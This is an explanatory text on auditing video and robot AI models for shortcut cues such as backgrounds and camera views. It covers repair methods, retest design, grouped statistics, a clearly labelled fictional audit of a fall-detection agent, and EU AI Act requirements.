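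The merged version runs the original video and the cut-out person through separate early layers, then combines the features. It keeps the useful context and gains a little ordinary accuracy, but it removes less than a sixth of the background errors. It also improves on only about 10 of the 713 mimed clips.

In the version with learned weighting, a small extra network outputs a number α between −1 and 1. The model multiplies the features of the person by 1 + α and those of the background by 1 − α. Zhou and colleagues designed this to balance the two. But when they added training clips of people on unrelated backgrounds, the model's scores became almost the same as those of the person-only model, presumably because α had moved close to 1, which almost removes the background features.

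Adding those clips to the ordinary whole-frame model's training data cut background errors by 9 points and accuracy on ordinary clips by 3.4 points. Some of the improvement may come from training on pasted people, because the swapped test clips contain them too. But accuracy also rose on the mimed clips, which contain no pasted people, so the repair probably did more than teach the model to cope with editing.

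The best row depends on the written claim. The broadcaster sorting its archive would let the model use the background, while the ski patrol might accept much worse performance on ordinary clips to stop the model from relying on it.

### Rewording the question

A developer who can't retrain a video-language model can still change its prompt. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the swapped clips with five answers to choose from. With a neutral question, it chose the action that matched the background 51.4% of the time and the person's action 39.1%. Telling it to consider only the person changed these rates to 47.0% and 40.9%.

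Another prompt put "a video of a human" before each answer. It lowered the rate at which the model chose the background's action to 46.7%, slightly below the rate with the instruction, but the rate for the person's action also fell, to 33.9%. The model now chose one of the three random answers about twice as often. An auditor who tracked only background errors would have preferred this prompt to the instruction, even though it was the worse of the two.

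They then had GPT-4.1 write 20 prompts, using each prompt's scores as feedback for the next. The best one lowered the background rate to 41.6% and raised the person rate to 46.7%. Small differences in wording had a large effect. All eight prompts that began with "ignore" or "disregard" brought the background rate below 44%, while ten of the other twelve left it above 46%. One of those ten, which ended by telling the model not to use any background information, left it at 50.3%.

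A prompt is therefore a fragile repair, since a user's own wording or a model update could undo it. Zhou and colleagues also scored these prompts only on swapped clips, so they did not measure how the best one affects accuracy on ordinary footage.

### Separating appearance from movement

In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) left the main model's videos unedited and trained a second model alongside it. The second model receives only static information, for example from shuffled or frozen frames. Training pushes the two models' features towards statistical independence, so that the main model has to use information the static one lacks. In some versions, training also penalises the main model if its features reveal what kind of place the video shows.

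The loss of ordinary accuracy varied with the data. On UCF101, one version lowered the background-error rate from 32.7% to 25.7% and reduced ordinary accuracy by half a point. On 32 Kinetics actions chosen because people need the order of the frames to recognise them, the version with the fewest background errors lowered the rate from 36.3% to 27.5%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 80.9% to 69.5%.

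Training minimised the dependence between features, but this measure was a poor guide to how many background errors the model made. Of the six repaired versions tested on the 32 Kinetics actions, the one whose features were closest to independent made the most background errors, and the one whose features were furthest from independent made the fewest. A developer's report that the features have separated therefore cannot replace a background-swap test.

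### Filtering the training questions

If a model can answer a training question without the video, training on that question rewards it for relying on the text. Zhang and colleagues, who found the high blind scores on Video-MME, applied the same check to Video-R1-260K, a collection of 263,071 questions about videos and images. They removed every question that GPT-5-mini answered correctly from the text alone, which left 69.1% of the collection. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

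With 64 frames per video, these are the average scores on three benchmarks:

| Model | All questions | Questions that need the video |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 57.2% | 46.3% |
| Trained on all the questions | 53.3% | 42.9% |
| Trained on the filtered questions | 59.5% | 47.9% |

The headline gain of 6.2 points is the difference between the last two rows. Compared with the original model, the gain is 2.3 points.

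The filter may not explain all 6.2 points either. The model in the middle row is Video-R1, an earlier system trained on worked examples before the reinforcement learning. A version trained only on worked examples had already dropped about 9 points on MMVU with 16 frames, so that stage could account for much of the difference. Training on a random 69.1% of the questions, with everything else the same, would isolate the effect of the filter.

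The scores also don't show that the repaired model relies less on text. It improved by 1.6 points on questions that need the video and by 2.3 on all questions, so it must have improved at least as much on the ones that don't need it. Blind runs, without the video, before and after training would show whether the model's reliance on text had changed. A text filter also doesn't remove visual shortcuts, such as the crash mat.

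### Correcting a model while it answers

CLEAR, the remedy that Liang and colleagues proposed for misleading moments in long videos, involves no training. The system runs the same model on the full video, on the question alone, and on the few clips that the model attends to most. In the last layers, just before the answer, it compares the internal states h from the three runs and adjusts the first:

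h_new = h_full + α(h_full − h_question) + α(h_full − h_clips)

This moves the state away from the one the model would produce from the wording or the striking clips alone. Each correction applies only if the two states differ by more than a set amount.

On S-MME, the set of questions with a tempting wrong option, CLEAR raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 20.5% to 26.5% and reduced how often the model chose the tempting option from 44.0% to 36.9%. The model still chose the tempting option more often than the right one.

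Correcting a model's reliance on one cue doesn't always make it rely more on another. When Liang and colleagues corrected only for wording, the model also chose the tempting option less often in cases with a misleading clip, 43.5% of the time instead of 46.2%. Applying both corrections lowered this to 39.6%.

Strengthening the correction by raising α from 0.15 to 0.35 lowered the tempting choices by another 0.8 points but also lowered accuracy by 1.7. CLEAR takes 1.78 times as long as the plain model with the same 64 frames. It also needs access to internal states, so customers who can only query a closed model can't use it.

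### Repairing robot policies

Xing and colleagues repaired the π0 policy that chose between two bags according to the camera view. They added demonstrations of a third object, filmed by both cameras, which gave the two views a task in common. Although the new demonstrations showed neither bag, the shortcut score fell from 0.6 to 0, and success with swapped cameras rose from 20% to 75%.

In a second repair, an image generator redrew every frame from the other camera's position. This reduced the shortcut score to 0.15 and raised success to 55%. If these figures also come from 20 trials each, the difference between the two repairs could be due to chance.

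More varied footage doesn't always help, however. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, tested several repairs on simulated LIBERO tasks, again pairing tasks with camera views in training and swapping them in the test:

| Training | Success, usual views | Success, swapped views | Follows the view instead of the instruction |
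|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| With varied footage added | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| DILL without prediction | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| Full DILL | 66% | 58% | 5% |

The added footage raised ordinary success by 14 points but barely reduced reliance on the shortcut. A developer who checked only the first column would have concluded that the repair worked. The shortcut probably remained because the variety came from other robot data. The LIBERO demonstrations still paired each task with one range of views, a pairing that Xing and colleagues had broken.

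DILL, the full method, uses two encoders. One learns to give the same features to the same stretch of video even when the lighting, background or camera changes, and the other learns to capture those changes. The policy is then trained to predict the first encoder's features for the next moments and to keep its own features for the present moment independent of the second encoder's. In the third row of the table, the policy stops using the shortcut even without the prediction. Here, prediction mostly improves ordinary success.

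On the visual changes in LIBERO-Plus, DILL averaged 69.1%, compared with 57.7% for OpenVLA-OFT when both used a single outside camera. But OpenVLA-OFT did better on unaltered tasks (95.3% to 81.6%) and on changed backgrounds (93.6% to 70.0%). DILL's advantage came from moved cameras and image noise, so it would be a worse choice for a robot with a fixed camera and clean images.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that DILL targets only visual cues. It isn't designed to stop a robot arm from reaching for the place where an object was in training.

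### The retest

Preparation for the retest starts before the repair. The auditor divides the altered clips into two sets with no rooms, people or objects in common, gives one to the developer and keeps the other sealed. Once the developer returns the repaired model, the auditor runs four kinds of test on both the old and the new version:

1. **The original tests**, with the same clips, prompts and scoring, to check that the failure has gone.
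2. **The sealed altered clips**, preferably with some made by a different editing method, to check that the repair works beyond the examples the developer had.
3. **Tests for other cues**, starting with those that occur alongside the repaired one in the training data.
4. **Ordinary clips**, scored separately for each label, to find out what the repair cost.

Suppose these are the shares of falls that a detector catches before and after a repair for the crash mat:

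| Test clips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 90% |
| Mat removed, developer's set | 70% | 88% |
| Mat removed, sealed set | 71% | 80% |
| Curtain removed | 85% | 74% |

On the developer's clips, removing the mat used to lower the detector's score by 22 points and now lowers it by 2. On the sealed clips it still lowers the score by 10, so the repair has removed only about half of the problem. Removing the curtain now lowers the score by 16 points, up from 7. The original test alone would have missed both findings. The auditor also needs the clips of people walking across a mat, in case the detector now simply reports falls more readily.

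Kim and colleagues included a test of the second kind on a real robot. They tried the types of change used to train DILL's encoders, as well as new types: cast shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter in front of the camera. The repaired policy succeeded in 83.8% of trials with the types used in training, compared with 48.3% for the unrepaired policy. With the new types, the rates were 82.0% and 64.0%.

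Retraining also changes scores by chance. When Li and colleagues trained the same models three times on HMDB51, accuracy on unrelated backgrounds varied with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 points. A gain of 2 points after one retraining may therefore be due to chance. If resources allow, retraining the unrepaired version as well shows how much scores change without the repair.

### Keeping the audit set out of the repair

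Developers can spoil an audit set without training on it. Suppose a developer tries 20 repairs, each of which really gets 70% of altered clips right, and keeps the one with the best score on 200 audit clips. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 3.2 points

The highest of 20 independent scores would be about 6 points above the true value of 70% on average, so the chosen repair would appear to reach 76%. Scores on the same clips aren't fully independent, which reduces this overestimate but doesn't eliminate it. On fresh clips, the repair would average 70%.

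Training on the audit clips, or on others made the same way, does more harm because the model can learn the artifacts of the editing. This was probably part of what happened when Fukuzawa and colleagues trained a model on blank backgrounds.

Zhou and colleagues used 25% of their swapped clips to tune the prompts and the other 75% to score them. This kept the scoring clips out of GPT-4.1's feedback, but the reported improvement of "up to" 9.85 points is still the best of 20 results on those clips. Picking the best result exaggerates the improvement, though probably only slightly, since half of the prompts did nearly as well. Testing the chosen prompt once on a third set of clips would have removed the exaggeration. Liang and colleagues likewise use the CLEAR strength with the highest accuracy on S-MME, but this choice is unlikely to explain the improvement because CLEAR also made gains on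 other benchmarks.

A sealed test set stays useful only while its results don't guide the repair. If the model fails and the auditor sends back the failed clips, those clips become development material, and the next retest needs new ones. Reporting only which kind of test the model failed reveals less, but a developer who submits 20 versions and receives 20 verdicts is still using the audit set to choose among repairs. The auditor should agree with the developer on the number of attempts in advance and film or edit enough clips for each one.

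## Deciding what a test result supports before release

Deciding whether to release a system starts with the written claim about its intended use, because the harm an error causes depends on that use. Failing to detect a person's fall, for example, does far more harm than leaving a clip out of a broadcaster's archive search results.

### From the intended use to a list of tests

The following example and its results are fictional. A home-monitoring agent looks after older people who live alone. Several cameras record each home, and the agent chooses which recordings to open and whether to call a carer. Its developer claims, "When an adult falls indoors and stays down, the agent calls a carer within ten minutes in at least 90% of cases. It calls for at most 2% of ordinary events, such as someone kneeling to clean."

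The auditor lists the situations that this claim covers, what might change in each, and the harm if the agent follows the wrong cue:

| Situation | Cue that may mislead the agent | Likely mistake | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone without a walking frame falls | The frame, visible in most training falls | No call | Hours on the floor |
| Someone falls at 4 a.m. | The time, since most training falls happen in the evening | The agent never opens the footage | Hours on the floor, with nobody awake to notice |
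| Someone falls in a dim room | Brightness | No call | Hours on the floor |
| Someone falls on a bare floor | The rug in the training footage | No call | Hours on the floor |
| Someone exercises on the floor | Lying down, which usually follows a fall in training | A needless call | A wasted visit, and carers who start to ignore calls |

The auditor can use the last column to decide how strict each test should be. The list also shows gaps in testing. For example, if nobody has filmed falls in a dim room, the developer should either test that case or remove dim rooms from the claim.

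### Recurring scenes shrink the evidence

Clips from one kitchen share its light, furniture and camera angle, so a model that fails on one of them will often fail on others. The design effect measures how much evidence this costs. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for groups of students, and it works equally well for clips:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of clips per kitchen, and ρ is the within-kitchen correlation. A ρ of 0 means that results from the same kitchen are no more alike than results from different kitchens, and a ρ of 1 means that all results from the same kitchen are identical.

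With 400 clips from 20 kitchens and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7, so the clips carry about as much information as 400/6.7 ≈ 60 independent clips. If the model gets 90% of the 400 right, the margin of error is about 8 points instead of the 3 points that 400 independent clips would give.

More clips from the same kitchens hardly help:

| Clips | Kitchens | Design effect at ρ = 0.3 | Equivalent independent clips |
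|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 6.7 | 60 |
| 800 | 20 | 12.7 | 63 |
| 400 | 100 | 1.9 | 211 |

The equivalent number of independent clips can't exceed 20/0.3, or about 67, however many clips the auditor films in those 20 kitchens. Splitting by location keeps these kitchens out of the training data, but clips from the same kitchen still aren't independent.

The value of 0.3 is an assumption. Most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, according to the educational guide, although the range is wide. At 0.1, the 400 clips would provide as much information as about 138 independent clips. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured how grouping affects the standard error on three text benchmarks with related questions. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, adjusting for the grouping tripled the standard error. If the groups were equal in size, the three results would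 imply correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. An auditor should estimate ρ from the audit's own clips where possible and otherwise report the result for several values of ρ.

A paired test often loses less. A dark kitchen that lowers the score on both versions of a clip doesn't affect the difference between them, so only differences in the size of the drop matter. Let d be 1 for a pair that the model gets right only on the control version, −1 for a pair it gets right only on the altered version, and 0 otherwise. Miller's formula for the standard error of the average drop can then take this form:

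SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² ]

The inner sum adds the deviations from the average drop, d̄, over all pairs i in kitchen c. The outer sum runs over kitchens, and n is the total number of pairs. McNemar's test ignores the grouping by kitchen, so it can make a drop look more certain than it is.

The formula becomes unreliable when there are few kitchens. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' values, cites a rule of thumb that about 50 groups are needed. It warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that standard intervals were too narrow on small tests, even when adjusted for groups. They recommend Bayesian methods for grouped data. A simpler option is to calculate the average drop in each kitchen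 and treat the 20 averages as the data. The 95% interval then extends 2.09 standard errors either side of the mean instead of 1.96.

Repeated runs on one clip form a group too. An auditor who runs an agent five times on each of 100 clips should first average each clip's five results, because the test still contains only 100 clips.

### What zero failures proves

A model that makes no mistakes in a test may still make them in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

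(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

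The usual formula for a margin of error is useless here because, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, it gives a margin of zero when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. For a single accuracy figure, they recommend the Wilson interval, which stays sensible at both extremes, or a simple Bayesian one.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. An auditor can ask similar questions about a video test. The test will show zero failures if the grader misses wrong answers or if the misleading cue never appears in the clips.

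Recurring scenes also weaken this evidence. If the 300 trials took place in 20 homes and ρ is 0.3, they provide about as much information as 58 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 5%. This figure is rough, and the auditor has to take ρ from other results because a test without failures can't show how failures cluster. In the worst case, the home alone determines whether the model fails. Testing 20 homes without a failure would then still be compatible with failures in about one home in seven.

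### An invented audit

To test the fictional home-monitoring agent, an auditor films actors staging ten falls in each of 20 homes that the developer has never used. The agent calls the carer for 190 of the 200 falls, or 95%. If the falls were independent, the Wilson interval would run from 91% to 97%, which would support the claim that the agent calls the carer for at least 90% of falls. With a within-home correlation of 0.1, the interval runs from 89% to 98%, so the result does not support the claim, though only by a small margin.

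The auditor then changes one cue at a time in the recordings from every camera and pairs each altered recording of a fall with a control that has a similar but harmless edit. The auditor keeps the lighting the same when moving a fall to another time of night.

| Change | Control | Calls, control | Calls, altered | Only control right / only altered right | Drop in points (95% interval) | Worst home, altered |
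|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking frame removed | Chair removed | 188 | 162 | 32 / 6 | 13 (4 to 22) | 3 of 10 |
| Fall moved to 4 a.m. | Fall moved to 11 p.m. | 188 | 168 | 22 / 2 | 10 (6 to 14) | 6 of 10 |
| Room darkened | Same brightness, file saved again | 186 | 174 | 17 / 5 | 6 (1 to 11) | 6 of 10 |
| Rug replaced with bare floor | Rug replaced with another rug | 187 | 185 | 7 / 5 | 1 (−2 to 4) | 8 of 10 |

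The auditor calculated the intervals by treating each home as one observation. If the auditor had ignored the grouping by home, the interval for the walking frame would have run from 7 to 19.

Running four tests also raises the chance of a false positive. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes Holm's correction for this. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. Here the p-values are about 0.0001 for the 4 a.m. falls, 0.006 for the walking frame, 0.014 for the dark room and 0.5 for the rug, so the first three drops remain significant after the correction.

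The average drop for the walking frame combines very different results from different homes. Removing the frame makes no net difference in ten of them. Four others account for 19 of the 26 calls lost overall, and in all four a sofa hides part of the floor.

Some home will always have the lowest result, so the auditor checks whether chance could explain it. If the agent caught 81% of the altered falls in every home, only about 1% of such audits would include a home with three or fewer calls out of ten. The worst result in the 4 a.m. test is much less alarming, because with a uniform rate of 84%, about 70% of audits would include at least one home with six or fewer calls.

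The logs help explain why the agent missed falls at 4 a.m. In 19 of the 22 cases that it caught only at 11 p.m., it never opened the 4 a.m. footage that showed the fall.

Finally, the auditor films 15 ordinary events in each home, such as kneeling and stretching. The agent makes no needless calls in any of the 300 events. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the rate of needless calls, which would meet the claim of at most 2%. But allowing for the fact that the same homes recur across events raises the limit to about 5%, so the result doesn't support the claim.

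The auditor may conclude that the agent relies on the walking frame in some homes, because removing the frame from the clips hurts its performance more than removing a chair from the same clips. They may also conclude that the agent searches less reliably at 4 a.m. than at 11 p.m., and that the rug makes little difference in homes like these.

The dark-room result is weaker evidence of a shortcut because darkening a clip also hides the person, so the drop may come from lost visual information. The result still counts against the claim, which does not exclude dim rooms.

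The explanation involving the sofas is only a hypothesis, because the auditor noticed it after seeing the results. It needs a test in new homes. The auditor also cannot conclude that the agent has no other shortcuts, since the tests covered only four cues, or that it will catch 95% of real falls, since actors may fall differently from frail people.

### What European law requires

*Article 9* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Providers must also reduce the remaining risk to a level judged acceptable.

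*Article 10* requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative for the intended purpose and to take account of the setting in which people will use the system. Providers must look for gaps in the data and for biases likely to affect health and safety. Data on falls filmed in one laboratory would be hard to defend under these rules if the product is meant for private homes.

*Article 15*, in the text from before the law's July 2026 amendment, requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its environment. None of the three articles mentions shortcuts or spurious correlations, or requires a test on altered videos. An auditor could reasonably argue that a shortcut that causes missed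 falls is a bias affecting safety under Article 10 and a lack of robustness under Article 15, but that is an interpretation. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

These duties don't apply yet. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). It sets two dates:

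- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they fall under the product laws in Annex I.

According to the regulation, compliance has been harder than expected partly because technical standards arrived late. If a high-risk system was on the market before its compliance date, the duties generally apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

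Whether a home monitor counts as high-risk may depend on what its provider intends it to do. Under the amendment's explanation of "safety component", a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health or safety, but not if it is meant only for convenience or user assistance. A fall alarm seems to have a safety function, but that alone doesn't determine whether it is high-risk.

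### Official guidance and developers' reports

In the United States, the FDA's draft guidance for medical devices that use AI comes closer to naming the problem. Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* summarises the guidance's account of bias, which includes a model's reliance on correlations with no plausible biological mechanism. That describes a spurious correlation without using the term. A fall alarm that relied on the presence of a walking frame in the video would raise much the same concern.

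General testing guidance is less helpful for a release decision. NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement, published a best-practice document for evaluators in July 2026. The document doesn't cover how to interpret results or test agents, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, introduces a draft on language-model benchmarks and says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

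PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started testing models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with large vision-language models. Keeping the test data secret prevents developers from training on the answers, but a model may still rely on shortcuts.

Developers report their own tests in model cards or system cards. A video benchmark score in one of these is weak evidence for a release decision unless the card also gives the blind baseline and results on altered clips. If it doesn't, the auditor should ask whether the developer ran those tests. The auditor should also check the number of frames and the exact model version used, since either may differ from the product under audit.

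### A fixed limit or a case-by-case argument

A fixed limit might allow accuracy to fall by no more than 5 points when any cue is altered. Because everyone knows the limit before testing starts, a developer can't argue afterwards that a failure was unimportant. Article 9's requirement for predefined thresholds supports this approach.

A limit on how far the detection rate may drop when videos are edited can favour the worse system. A fall detector that drops from 95% to 88% could fail while one that drops from 70% to 67% passes, although the first detects more falls on both the original and edited videos. A mild edit can also let a system pass when a stronger edit would have made it fail.

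The rule must also specify how to treat uncertainty. If a system fails only when its whole interval lies above 5 points, the invented agent fails on the 4 a.m. falls. It passes on the walking frame, which has the largest average drop, because the walking frame's interval starts at 4. This rule gives developers a reason to test in few homes. If a system passes only when its whole interval lies below 5 points, the agent passes only on the rug. This stricter rule encourages developers to test in more homes.

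A case-by-case argument starts from the harm. The drop at 4 a.m. is smaller than the one for the walking frame, but arguably more serious, because a person who falls then may lie undiscovered until morning. If new tests confirm that hidden floors cause the walking-frame problem, an installer might be able to fix it by moving the camera. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* offers criteria for adjusting controls such as human oversight to the risk scenario. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable under Article 9 also calls for this kind of judgement.

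When results are judged case by case, a developer who wants to release a product can find a reason to accept almost any of them. For a safety product, it is better to use the case-by-case argument to choose the limits, then fix them before testing. For the invented agent, the auditor could require the lower end of the interval for the share of falls detected to be above 90% in every situation on the list, and require a retest in any home where the agent does unusually badly.

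The agent doesn't meet that standard. It catches 81% of falls without the walking frame, 84% at 4 a.m. and 87% in dark rooms. The auditor should advise against releasing it as a fall alarm. The results might still justify a trial in homes where residents keep their existing alarms and carer checks, so that nobody's safety depends on the agent.
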